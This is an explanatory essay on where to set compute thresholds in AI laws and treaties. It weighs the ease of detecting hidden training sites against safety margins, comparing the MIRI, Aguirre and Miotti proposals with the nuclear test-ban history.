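# How high to set compute thresholds for AI: ease of monitoring against other aims

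## What a compute threshold is and how its height sets what must be watched

A compute threshold is the amount of computing power above which a law or international agreement applies special rules to AI. Developers whose training exceeds the threshold must report it, get permission first, or not do it at all, while those who stay below can train models as they like. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations for training one model, and several draft treaties that would slow or halt the most advanced AI set others, some higher and some lower.

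Where to set a compute threshold depends partly on danger and partly on how easily the rules can be enforced. Very large training projects need sites full of chips that draw as much electricity as a sizeable town, and outsiders can find those sites. Small projects fit in ordinary buildings, so they are harder to find. A high threshold is therefore easier to enforce, but it leaves more development outside the rules, some of which might turn out to be dangerous. Even people who want such rules disagree about how much ease of enforcement should count.

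### Counting operations

"Compute" is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. During training, the model learns as a computer feeds it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters. Running the finished model is called inference. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

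FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which performs 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

Clusters contain chips of many makes, so rule-writers need a common unit. Most have settled on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10^15. Their paper is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the danger from AI much smarter than people. "16-bit" describes how precisely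 the chip stores each number, and the same chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Under the draft treaty, the official total is either the 16-bit equivalent or the number of operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit does not lower the total.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out two ways to work out the total for a training run. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the length of the run and by the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Language-model training usually manages between 20% and 60%, since parts of each chip sit idle until data arrive from memory or an earlier calculation finishes. The model-based method needs no chips at all:

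training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to correct the model takes about four more. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more careful calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The hardware and model methods usually agree, and even when an estimator has to guess some of the inputs, they differ by at most a factor of two. That difference is tolerable when the proposed thresholds are a hundred or a thousand times apart.

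### Why compute and not something closer to the danger

Limits on training compute, measured in FLOP, stand in for limits on what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limits would ideally apply to capabilities directly. But people learn a model's capabilities only after training it, and by then a dangerous model already exists. Compute, by contrast, can be known in advance, because a run that uses ten thousand chips for months has to be planned, so the developer can state the total before it starts.

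Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the errors it makes in prediction. Compute correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy". Refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more compute would. Algorithmic efficiency also keeps improving, which reduces the compute needed for a given capability. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete for such reasons. Heim and Koessler answer that compute is good enough for a first filter, as long as closer tests of the model follow. They also point out that compute is hard to game. A developer could tune a model to score just below a threshold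 on a capability test without making it much weaker, but training with less compute and the same methods does produce a weaker model.

Compute can also be checked from outside, which is the property that matters most here. A cloud company can see how much compute a customer has used without looking at the customer's code or data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of independent scientists, adds that large-scale compute is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it takes up physical space. It also notes that governments can withhold chips but not a published method, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

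### Lines on runs and lines on sites

A training threshold applies to the total FLOP of one training run, while a cluster threshold applies to the speed or number of chips at one site or in one network, whatever the chips are doing. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a training threshold of 10^26 operations. It also set a cluster threshold, which according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covered sites with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking of 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s together reach 10^20 operations per second.

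By comparison, the cluster line in the MIRI draft is 16 H100-equivalents, around $500,000 of hardware in 2025. The draft also has to define "cluster", because an owner could otherwise split one large site into many small ones. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a job together. They also set a limit on the chips' total memory. *Article II*, a nearly identical set of definitions on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets a limit only on speed.

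Thresholds also differ in what happens when a developer crosses them. Activity above a strict threshold is forbidden, while activity above a monitored threshold is legal but must be declared and monitored. The MIRI draft has both, with a strict training threshold at 10^24 FLOP and a monitored one at 10^22. The strict threshold is normally the higher of the two. Heim and Koessler give the general reason that compute is a crude measure, so any compute threshold will cover some harmless models, and more burdensome rules should therefore have higher thresholds.

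None of the legal regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares imposes duties based on compute used for inference, so in current law a "compute threshold" nearly always means a training threshold.

### From FLOP to chips, days and megawatts

Time connects the two sorts of line. Rearranging the hardware method gives

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

An H100 rated at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 8-bit arithmetic performs 10^15 operations a second at 50% utilisation, settings that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. A site with 100,000 of these chips performs 10^20 operations a second and reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 11.6 days. In the same time, a site with 1,000 chips reaches 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rough figure of 1 megawatt (MW) of electricity per 1,000 H100-equivalents.

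| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 1 week | 2 years | 198 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 28 hours | 116 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |

With 16-bit arithmetic, all the times in the table double. Sixteen chips then need two weeks for 10^22 FLOP, four years for 10^24 and almost 400 years for 10^26. The 100,000-chip site needs 23 days for 10^26. If utilisation falls to 20%, these times become two and a half times as long.

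The formula gives a reasonable estimate for a real case. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 16-bit speed and an assumed 40% utilisation, that should have taken about 67 days, in line with the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as normal for a large run.

If a violator is willing to train for that normal length, about four months, the table also shows how small a site could break the rule. Exceeding a 10^26 threshold takes some 10,000 chips and 10 MW, exceeding a 10^24 threshold takes about 100 chips and 100 kW, and exceeding a 10^22 threshold takes a single chip. The smallest site that inspectors need to worry about therefore shrinks in proportion to the threshold.

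Longer training runs need fewer chips, so the sites can be smaller still. Erben and colleagues report that people in the field think training runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year. A year-long run would need roughly 3,200 chips to reach 10^26 and 32 to reach 10^24. But that belief is based on companies racing one another, and a government cheating on a worldwide halt may feel less hurry. The MIRI team remarks that two years on 16 chips would be unprecedentedly long and that someone might detect it. That is fair, but much depends on how likely detection is.

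By the same arithmetic, a cluster threshold sets a minimum time for reaching the training threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several proposals, and the implied times vary a lot. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, forbids training runs above 10^27 FLOP and clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, the largest legal cluster would take more than six years to reach the training limit. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets the same training limit but allows clusters ten times faster, which could reach it in under eight months. In the MIRI draft, the largest cluster that nobody has to declare would take two years to reach the strict threshold but only a week to reach the monitored one.

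### The case for height, and what competes with it

The MIRI team wrote that ease of monitoring is generally a reason to set thresholds higher, because 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24 FLOP. The two runs take equally long in the table, but the larger one draws about 100 MW and the smaller about 1 MW.

The word for what changes between them is monitorability: how likely it is that somebody would notice a breach, and could show that it was one, with the means available. The hard case for monitorability is the hidden facility, a site with AI chips that its owner has not declared to whoever monitors the rule. Having made the observation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team gave it little weight in its own draft, chiefly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. Other considerations pull on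 the line as well:

- The margin against dangerous capability. If the scale at which models become dangerous is unknown, a cautious rule-writer stays well below the best guess. This pulls the line down, and the worse the feared outcome, the harder it pulls.
- The benefits forgone. A strict line also rules out useful models that nobody will now train. That is a reason to set it higher. It weighs much less on a monitored line, where the work can still go ahead.
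- The burden on harmless users. Reports and inspections cost developers money, and a regulator can examine only so many models properly. A low line brings in universities and small firms. Enforcement gets dearer too, since, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, more actors are then able to break the rule.
- Accidental breaches. People should not cross the line through ordinary computing without realising it. The MIRI team thinks 10^22 FLOP is safe in this respect, as hobbyists rarely own 16 H100s to run for a week.
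- How long the line stays meaningful. Algorithmic efficiency means that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP next year will be more capable than one trained with 10^24 today. Rule-writers can start low to allow for this, or keep lowering the line. Erben and colleagues mention a pull the other way, since society may build up defences against a capability that once looked alarming.

Other aims besides ease of monitoring also favor a high threshold. Someone might want one to spare small firms or to keep useful models legal, and have no interest in hidden facilities. The case for a low threshold rests mostly on keeping a margin below the dangerous level of compute, and on the expectation that this level will fall each year. Lowering the threshold to keep up would make monitoring harder over time, because inspectors would have to find smaller sites with each cut.

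### Known companies and suspicious states

How much this matters depends on whom the rule is for. A domestic law deals mostly with companies that the regulator can name, which have offices, cloud contracts and products on sale. The laws so far rely on those companies to report their own compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no independent technical check on the figures in any of the three jurisdictions it examines. To detect undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest making cloud companies identify their large customers, keeping a register of big clusters, protecting whistleblowers, and investigating models that perform suspiciously well for the compute their makers report. They expect these methods to have limited reach without new legal powers. Still, a company that trains a model to sell it must eventually reveal the model.

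A government can put a computing site on a military base, refuse entry to inspectors and never release what it trains. Scher and colleagues expect that in an agreement between the United States and China, each will assume the other is hiding chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does not replace outside verification, and that hardware used for verification between such rivals would have to resist tampering.

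Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of such an agreement into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure that declared chips do only permitted work, bring every new chip into a declared site, and find chips that have already been hidden. The second task requires chip tracking, a record of each chip from manufacture to its place of use. They judge that the first two tasks stay workable as the threshold falls, though at a rising cost, but that the search for hidden sites does not. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP therefore mostly means more firms and more paperwork for a regulator of known companies, but two states that distrust each other would have to look for hidden sites of about 100 chips instead of about 10,000.

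## The case for a line high enough to check

Suppose the United States and China agree to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Either government could secretly break the ban at a site with about 100 chips, small enough to fit in a shipping container. If one did, the ban would restrain only the other. If the danger is a model that could do damage anywhere in the world, the government that complied would have given up its large runs and be hardly any safer.

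In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that states may refuse to limit their AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. The researchers therefore think verification could be crucial for reaching agreements as well as for keeping them. If they are right, a low threshold that nobody can check may achieve less than a high one that inspectors can check, because states might never agree to the low one.

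Suspicion can undo an agreement even when both sides comply. An honest government cannot easily prove that it has no secret site with 100 chips, because it would have to open nearly every sizeable building in the country to inspectors. Its rival may then start its own secret project as insurance. Showing that there is no secret site with 100,000 chips is much easier.

Lower thresholds also increase the number of places inspectors have to look. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The estimate for data centres above 100 kW, enough for about 100 H100s, is 10,000 to 30,000. Millions of ordinary commercial customers also draw around 100 kW, and any of them could be hiding chips. If a detection method wrongly flagged one building in a hundred, inspectors would face ten false alarms among 1,000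 large sites and 10,000 among a million small ones.

Every visit exposes something to outsiders, and with a low threshold inspectors would visit hospitals, universities and offices. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. One of their remedies is to check only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of chips working for several months. At the settings used earlier, 3,000 H100s running for three months perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so checks would start at roughly that level.

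They also note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That is reasonable when inspectors ask to see a few very large sites. A state that has to open thousands of ordinary buildings has plausible reasons to refuse, so its refusal is much weaker evidence that it is hiding something.

Whistleblowers are also more likely to expose a large site than a small one. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. A 100 MW site needs builders, electricians and a large technical staff, whereas a few trusted people could run 100 chips.

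A reader commenting on the MIRI post about thresholds thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One H100 can perform that much computation in about 27 hours. The reader argued that nobody could practically enforce a limit so low, so a sensible plan must not depend on enforcing it. This is a good reason to think that the threshold must be high enough to enforce, but it doesn't show that it must be as high as 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

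### Who proposes high thresholds, and why

Three published plans set strict thresholds well above MIRI's. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes one in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose another in *A Narrow Path*, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues published a third in 2025. The figures for the last two plans come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

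The last column of the table shows how many chips a violator would need to exceed the strict training threshold in 116 days, at the settings used earlier.

| Plan | Strict training threshold | Strict speed threshold | Registration or licensing: training | Registration or licensing: speed | Chips to break the training ban in 116 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100-equivalents) | 100,000 |
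| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100-equivalents) | 100,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none | 1,000 |

The third plan's threshold is high only compared with MIRI's. A site with 1,000 chips is well below the size that satellites can reliably detect, so someone who cared mainly about monitoring would want a threshold above 10^25 FLOP.

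A high strict threshold can also be combined with a lower threshold for monitoring. Under the plan by Miotti and colleagues, licensing starts at 100 H100-equivalents, so the authorities would still have to track many small sites. But missing one would matter less than under a low strict threshold, because a hidden cluster of 100 H100s would need more than 300 years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes only that developers register runs above his 10^25 FLOP threshold in a government database, although Koopmanschap and Barten class this threshold as licensing. Clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission to keep computing from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. His limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to how fast a finished model runs, not to the cluster that trains it. A cluster of that speed would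 take under eight months to reach 10^27 FLOP, as noted earlier, but his plan would let a developer get there sooner by training on a faster one.

Of the three plans, Aguirre's comes closest to arguing from ease of monitoring. He writes that limits must be hard and unambiguous for anyone to verify and enforce them. He presents it as an advantage that his rules apply to a few large companies and fairly large clusters. Because so few firms make AI chips, he expects that checking compliance would require only a handful of them to cooperate. He also expects that overseers could rely on usage data, without seeing models or training data.

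Yet he chose the figure of 10^27 FLOP for a different reason, which is that no developer had used that much compute on one system when he wrote. He says that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a higher or lower figure. He also concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent human-level AI that could seriously disrupt society, unless the limit is quite low.

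Aguirre intends the cap to stop a runaway to superintelligence. For dangerous systems below it, he relies on strict legal liability and on government approval before training. These measures partly answer the complaint that a high threshold leaves dangerous models unregulated, but they work best on companies that the authorities already know about. A secret government project could ignore all of these rules.

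In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti proposed a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21. He used compute as a proxy for capability and expected states to lower the thresholds as methods improved. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes another plan by Miotti and Akash Wasil, which would allow only a multinational consortium to develop models above 10^24 FLOP.

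The strict threshold of 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path* is a thousand times higher. The paper presents its first set of measures as a way to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, which is again an aim about capability. But its speed limit also helps monitors. The largest legal cluster would need years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors who took a year to find a somewhat larger illegal cluster would usually still find it before it reached the threshold.

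Al Ramiah and colleagues focus mostly on controlling chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the Al Ramiah plan includes export controls, caps on chip production and technical limits on the chips, but no method of finding hidden facilities. Aguirre's plan has none either. The difficulty of finding hidden sites is therefore unlikely to have determined the height of either threshold. The case for putting ease of monitoring first comes more from people who study verification than from those who drafted the high thresholds.

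All of these plans come from outside government. As of early October 2026, no government appears to have publicly proposed a compute threshold in the AI talks that the United States and China announced in September.

### The nuclear test bans

Negotiators faced a similar choice when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in 1958 on a ban on all nuclear tests. Monitors could detect explosions in the air from far away, partly by collecting radioactive debris. An underground explosion often left little evidence except a tremor, and the tremor from a small explosion could look like an earthquake.

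Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a worldwide network of some 170 land stations, with a few ships, could usually identify underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15. Within months, new measurements by American scientists suggested that this conclusion was too optimistic. Other scientists calculated that a country could muffle the tremor by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity.

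In February 1960 the Eisenhower administration proposed a threshold instead of a complete ban. States would stop testing in the atmosphere, in the oceans and, as far as monitors could check, in space. Underground, they would stop tests that produced a seismic magnitude above 4.75, which American officials equated with roughly 20 kilotons. The proposal set the limit in seismic magnitude so that monitors could compare a reading with it without first estimating the bomb's size.

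The Soviet Union accepted the idea in March on condition that both sides also suspend smaller tests while scientists worked on better detection. Relations worsened in May, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the proposal failed. Later talks stalled over inspections. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three and regarded any beyond that as a cover for spying.

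The three governments then dropped underground tests from the ban because they could not agree how to check for them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in August 1963, forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and provides for no inspections. States could go on testing underground as long as the debris stayed within their own borders. The notes to the draft AI treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website cite the test ban as an example of negotiators working within the limits of verification, to support phasing in a low threshold.

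Under the treaty, American, British and Soviet tests no longer spread fallout through the air, and the agreement held despite the hostility between the parties. But the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and used them to develop new warheads. Soviet testing continued until 1990 and American testing until 1992.

In 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That was ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and far more than seismologists needed to detect an explosion. Critics thought the limit mainly suited the weapons designers, who could do most of their work below it. Difficulty of detection had been a real obstacle in 1960, but it cannot explain a limit this high. Similarly, a company or government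 that defends a high compute threshold for AI as easier to monitor may have other reasons for wanting it.

The generous limit also did not prevent arguments about compliance. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken it. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a bomb of the same size produced a stronger tremor at the Soviet site. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 the treaty finally came into force with new rules for measurement.

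Everyone knew these tests had happened and disagreed only about their size. A compute threshold has the same problem however high it is set. Estimates of a run's compute can differ by a factor of two, so a run close to the threshold could cause a dispute even if inspectors knew exactly where it took place. Raising the threshold makes the sites easier to find, but the estimates can still differ by the same factor.

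### Effective verification

American officials later gave a clearer account of how much checking is enough. In 1988 the Senate was considering a treaty to abolish American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant breach in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. A state using this standard can accept that it will miss some small breaches, but it has to judge which breaches would matter and how quickly it could respond.

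For a hidden training run, the standard amounts to an inequality:

time to find the site + time to respond < D / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Here D is the compute needed to train a model that would give the violator a decisive advantage or cause a disaster, and time is measured from the start of the training run. The right-hand side is the earlier formula for training time, with D in place of the legal threshold.

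Suppose that D is 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need 32 years to reach D, one with 10,000 would need 3.2 years, and one with 100,000 would need 116 days. If finding a site and responding took a year in all, inspectors would act in time at any site with fewer than about 32,000 chips. They would need to find larger sites sooner, but larger sites are also harder to hide. On these assumptions, a high threshold would work very well, and searching for clusters of 100 chips would add little.

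If D is 10^25 FLOP, inspectors who need a year would be in time only for sites with fewer than about 320 chips. A site with 1,000 chips would reach D in 116 days. The standard can't set the threshold by itself, because someone first has to estimate D. In nuclear arms control, officials could count missiles and warheads and argue about how many more would change the balance. Nobody has a comparable basis for saying how much compute makes a model dangerous. Baker and colleagues similarly say that inspectors might prove that a model used fewer than a given number of operations without anyone knowing whether that limit addresses the danger.

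### How far the comparison goes

One more small underground test did limited harm. Each superpower already had thousands of warheads, and another test helped its designers improve them. A state that secretly tested a 5-kiloton device under a complete ban would have learned something, but a single explosion would rarely have given it a decisive advantage. It was therefore reasonable for negotiators to tolerate small tests in return for stopping larger ones.

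A small training run may differ from a small military breach, because it produces a model that its owner can copy and use at once. If a run of 10^25 FLOP could produce a superintelligence, a single breach might cause the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent. The comparison is stronger if danger grows gradually with compute, so that a somewhat larger secret run produces a somewhat better model. A government could then treat small breaches much as Nitze treated small military ones, and concentrate on breaches that would change the balance.

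Limits on nuclear tests also became easier to check over time. The destructive power of a 5-kiloton bomb stayed the same while seismologists got better at detecting one, so states could agree on limits that they would once have rejected as impossible to check. By 1996 they had negotiated a treaty that bans all nuclear explosions, though it has never entered into force. AI monitors may likewise learn to find smaller sites, but more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so monitoring would have to improve faster than training methods do.

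After the 1963 test ban, states moved their nuclear tests underground and kept their weapons programmes going. Under a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, developers could likewise be expected to train just below it and to put more effort into getting more from the same compute. Every system that existed when Aguirre chose that figure would have been legal under it. If 10^25 FLOP could be enough for disaster, his cap would leave the dangerous run legal, and inspectors who found it would have no grounds under the cap to stop it.

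## The case for a low line despite weaker monitoring

MIRI's Technical Governance Team wants a ban that would cover such a run. Its strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The team accepts that a threshold this low makes breaches harder to find, and it ranks practical monitoring among its secondary considerations.

Scher and colleagues care most about the size of the possible loss. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement starts from the belief that a superintelligence built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, whoever built it. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and they write that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build such a system even once.

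### What the draft permits

Under the draft, anyone may train a new model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government concerned must notify an international technical body beforehand and show it the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The technical body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model, and can pause the run if it sees worrying abilities. Developers may use only methods on an approved list, which makes it harder to exploit the results of secret research.

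The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, with room for exemptions in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. A run of that size costs about a million dollars. It takes somewhat less compute than was used to train some freely available models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24).

The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is further training after a model's main run, for example to improve its reasoning, and the draft includes in it any training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people using these models, so they try only to prevent large changes to them.

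The team calls all these figures its current best guess. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### Why the line is so far below the frontier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the aim as letting the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk. A threshold that is too low wastes a great deal of value, and one that is too high could be disastrous. Choosing the right level requires knowing how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself, and the institute says nobody knows this.

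Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A company can therefore train several small models, draw a line through their losses and predict the loss of a much larger one.

But no one can tell from a predicted loss whether the larger model could design a biological weapon. Some researchers have tried to fill this gap by estimating how hard it would be to tell a model's output from a person's, and others by relating compute to scores on standard tests. The team replies that a test score is useful for this only if the test resembles real work, and that such tests are notoriously hard to build.

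Scaling laws also hold only while training methods and data quality stay the same. Both are improving quickly, so a curve fitted to last year's models gives a poor forecast of next year's. The team thinks reliable predictions might become possible if a halt took effect and methods stopped improving. There would then be better grounds for choosing a threshold, which is a reason to treat 10^24 FLOP as a starting point.

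The team also suspects that today's best models are close to having some dangerous abilities. It points out that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and that OpenAI plans to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Scher and colleagues argue against setting a high threshold now and lowering it when danger seems near. They say that no reliable method exists for predicting when a dangerous ability will appear, and that the halt has to come before anyone trains the dangerous model. Once such a model exists, people can copy it and run it on far less hardware than its training took, so governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive checks. Negotiators can raise a threshold that proves too low, but lowering one that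 proves too high does not remove the models that developers have already trained.

Delay would also make monitoring harder because more chips would spread around the world and governments would have longer to build secret sites. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before his team published the draft, Scher (2025) adds that a government expecting inspectors in a year might set up a hidden data centre before they came. Inspectors can at present watch a fairly small number of human researchers, but if AI systems did the research, inspectors would have to find out what those systems were working on. The low threshold makes breaches harder to see in the short run, but the team can fairly claim that an early halt protects the ability to monitor later.

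Scher compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. The driver knows the cliff is getting closer but not where it is, so braking is sensible.

The comparison supports stopping at the frontier, the level of the most capable models, more than it supports stopping far below that level. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the draft came out. That is 500 times the strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and the team did not think the resulting models were dangerous in the relevant sense. A run at the threshold with the same methods should produce a much weaker model. A run of that size would be dangerous only if methods became hundreds of times more efficient or testers were badly wrong about existing models.

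The team thinks both are possible. It expects one or two years to pass before any agreement takes effect, during which the compute needed for a given ability will fall. It also lists several reasons to distrust current tests, including that testers may not draw out everything a model can do. These are good reasons for some margin, but they don't show that the margin should be a factor of 500 rather than 50. The team calls its choice a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 FLOP will remain too little even if some people continue forbidden research.

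Someone could also want a low threshold to protect jobs. Even a modest improvement on today's models could put people out of work, so that person might want no model ever to surpass them. The team's purpose is to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. It hopes that the dangerous level is some way above today's models, and recommends staying below today's models only because it does not know how far above them that level is.

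### Why 16 chips

Inspectors cannot tell from outside how many FLOP a secret training run uses, but they can look for chips. The draft therefore requires owners to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and to keep it where inspectors can monitor it. This limit has to be low enough that any cluster exempt from declaration is too slow to break the training ban.

Sixteen chips would take two years to reach the strict threshold but only a week to reach the monitored one. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless. The mismatch with the post-training limit is worse, because sixteen chips can perform 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. An owner could therefore break the ban on large changes to old models with hardware that nobody has to declare.

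The team also wanted a threshold that would not affect ordinary people. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them match roughly 50 to 160 home computers. Some desktop cards that NVIDIA sells for AI work are often within a factor of three of a data-centre chip, but an owner would still need dozens to match 16 H100s.

Universities are nearer the line, since the limit of 16 H100s is about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. Many H100s come in servers of eight, so two such servers are exactly at the limit and a third in the same building puts the owner over it. A single GB200 NVL72, a newer NVIDIA server with 72 chips, exceeds the limit.

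The draft originally measured a cluster only by its speed. In April 2026 the team added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount that 16 H100s hold, and announced the change in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for a machine-learning conference says that robust rules would need other measures besides a cluster threshold, such as chip tracking and whistleblower programmes.

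Ease of monitoring did affect the choice of 16, which Scher and colleagues say they picked partly because lower thresholds would be increasingly infeasible to enforce. They expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their timetable for registering chips lists a single H100 as "Never". They add that nobody knows whether governments could monitor home computers, and that doing so would be wrong in any case.

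Even with a limit on how low it can go, the threshold would not be easy to enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The draft's table of detection methods lists no use for satellites or power monitoring against clusters of 100 chips or fewer. Inspectors would depend on mandatory reports, sales records, informants and monitoring of the black market. Scher says in his talk that finding small sites will be hard to verify internationally, and he hopes that most owners will be companies that obey the law. That hope is reasonable for private owners but much less so for a government that wants to cheat.

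A low cluster threshold makes it harder for inspectors to notice every breach, but easier to prove and act on those that are found. Suppose inspectors find 1,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse. Under the draft, the owner has broken the rule by failing to declare them, and inspectors do not have to show what the chips were doing. If owners had to declare only clusters above 10,000 chips, the discovery alone would not prove a breach, and inspectors would have to reconstruct past training from whatever records they could find.

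### Eight chips, or 64

Some people close to the team have proposed an even lower figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, suggest in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that monitoring might begin above eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. Scher used the same figure in August 2025, while his team was still working on its treaty, and put the cost of eight H100-equivalents at $200,000 to $300,000. The version published that November sets the line at 16, though according to the notes on the book's website, it might have to come down again, for example to eight.

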